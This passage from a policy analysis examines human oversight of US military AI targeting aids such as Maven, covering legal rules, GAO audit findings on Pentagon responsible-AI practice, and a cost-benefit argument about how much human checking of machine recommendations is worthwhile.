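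Much of the increase came from the larger number of strikes, since the minimum number of deaths per strike rose less, from about 0.39 to 0.52. President Trump had also loosened the rules for strikes in part of the country shortly before Maven arrived. We therefore can't tell from these figures whether Maven increased or reduced the harm from each strike. The Intercept considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved it. Maven could automatically log what it recommended and what people changed. This would cost almost nothing, but independent investigators would need access to the log.

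Monitoring also does little if nobody acts on the results. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, points out that no US rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Suspending a whole targeting system during a war could be dangerous, but commanders could suspend strikes on one kind of target, such as buildings whose records are old, until somebody has rechecked them.

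### What the rules require

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. It doesn't specify how many minutes or sources verification requires, or what error rate is acceptable. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the tools available. If software can bring up a recent photograph in ten seconds, a commander will find it harder to argue that there was no time to look at one. Since July 2023, the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* has required commanders to presume that people and objects are civilian unless the available information indicates otherwise.

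The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for realistic testing, trained operators and controls that people can readily understand. But the directive was written mainly for weapons, not for programs that only recommend targets, such as Maven, which can still influence thousands of strikes.

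The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, covers military AI in general. Governments that endorse it commit to testing systems for well-defined uses, training people to understand the systems' limits, and reducing the risk of automation bias. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding. It does not require reviewers to record their own assessment before seeing the system's output, or screens to show how old a record is.

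American rules on military AI may change. Wilbanks and Chappell (2026), in *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, describe moves in the Senate to regulate and restrict the Pentagon's use of AI, but see important gaps in civilian protection. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Hegseth directed officials to align existing AI policy with a push for faster adoption.

### Does the Pentagon follow its own principles?

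The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and a plan for applying them in 2022. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, examined the results in *Artificial Intelligence*, a report published on 14 October 2026. The plan has 64 lines of work, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026.

GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, including the armed services and two intelligence agencies, about one AI project each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) summarises the answers. Seven respondents expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after deployment, and the other three didn't know whether there would be any. Six of the ten had identified operational risks. Four said none of their project's requirements matched the department's tenets for responsible AI. But nine had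 created oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to.

Some safeguards are hard to apply in practice. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps could not use the Defense Department's responsible-AI tools on classified networks, where much targeting work takes place. The Air Force said that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This makes it harder to state a model's limits.

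The Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials doubted it would fill the rest during a reorganisation. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI that month. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. In April, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) had also urged federal agencies to collect lessons from buying AI and apply them to later purchases.

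Eisner's conclusion in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) is fair, but the findings don't show how common the problem is. Ten projects are less than 3% of 378, and GAO warns that they can't represent the whole department. The survey also covers procedures rather than how often projects make mistakes, and a project with an oversight board might still make many. GAO adds that under the January 2026 strategy, responsible AI includes using models free from suppliers' usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. This gives the armed forces more freedom to use a model but doesn't help an officer notice when it is wrong.

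In September 2026, witnesses told the US House's human rights commission that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university, but no serving officer, Pentagon official or supplier. The witnesses' warning is consistent with the arithmetic on unchecked approvals, but someone who has run a targeting cell could have told the commission how much checking takes place.

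### The case against more checking

Checks can also lead to deaths. Kahn argues that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and can increase the risk of accidents by adding to the load on people under stress. The F/A-18 catapult launch example is a good argument against making people approve each step of a fast, well-tested process, but a weaker one against checking a database weeks before an attack.

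Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. In the example with 1,000 recommendations, a careful reviewer stops 45 of the 50 wrongful strikes. If that reviewer also rejects 10% of the 950 correct recommendations, the force misses 95 military targets. If $C$ is the harm from a wrongful strike and $M$ is the harm from a missed target, the review is worthwhile only if $45C > 95M$, so a wrongful strike must be more than about twice as bad as a missed target.

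Delay has a similar effect on targets that move. Suppose a one-minute check catches 50% of the machine's errors and a ten-minute check catches 90%, but launchers fire or escape in 2% of cases during the short check and 20% during the long one. With a 5% error rate, the short check prevents an expected loss of $0.025C$ per recommendation and adds an expected loss of $0.019M$. Even a commander who considers the two mistakes equally bad should use the short check.

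Extending the check to ten minutes prevents a further $0.02C$ but adds $0.171M$, so it is worthwhile only if a wrongful strike is at least 8.6 times as bad as a missed target. The cautious commander in the drone example, who put the ratio at nine, should narrowly favor the longer check, and the other commander should reject it.

Each added round of checks also catches fewer errors. If 1,000 two-minute checks stop 45 errors, they take about 44 minutes of work per error. A second, independent round that catches 90% of the remaining 5 errors would take more than seven hours per error. That may still be worthwhile when an error could destroy a school, but checking every target twice could use up the time that the software saved. If a building has been on a target list for years, checking it before the campaign takes the same staff time but rarely lets a target escape.
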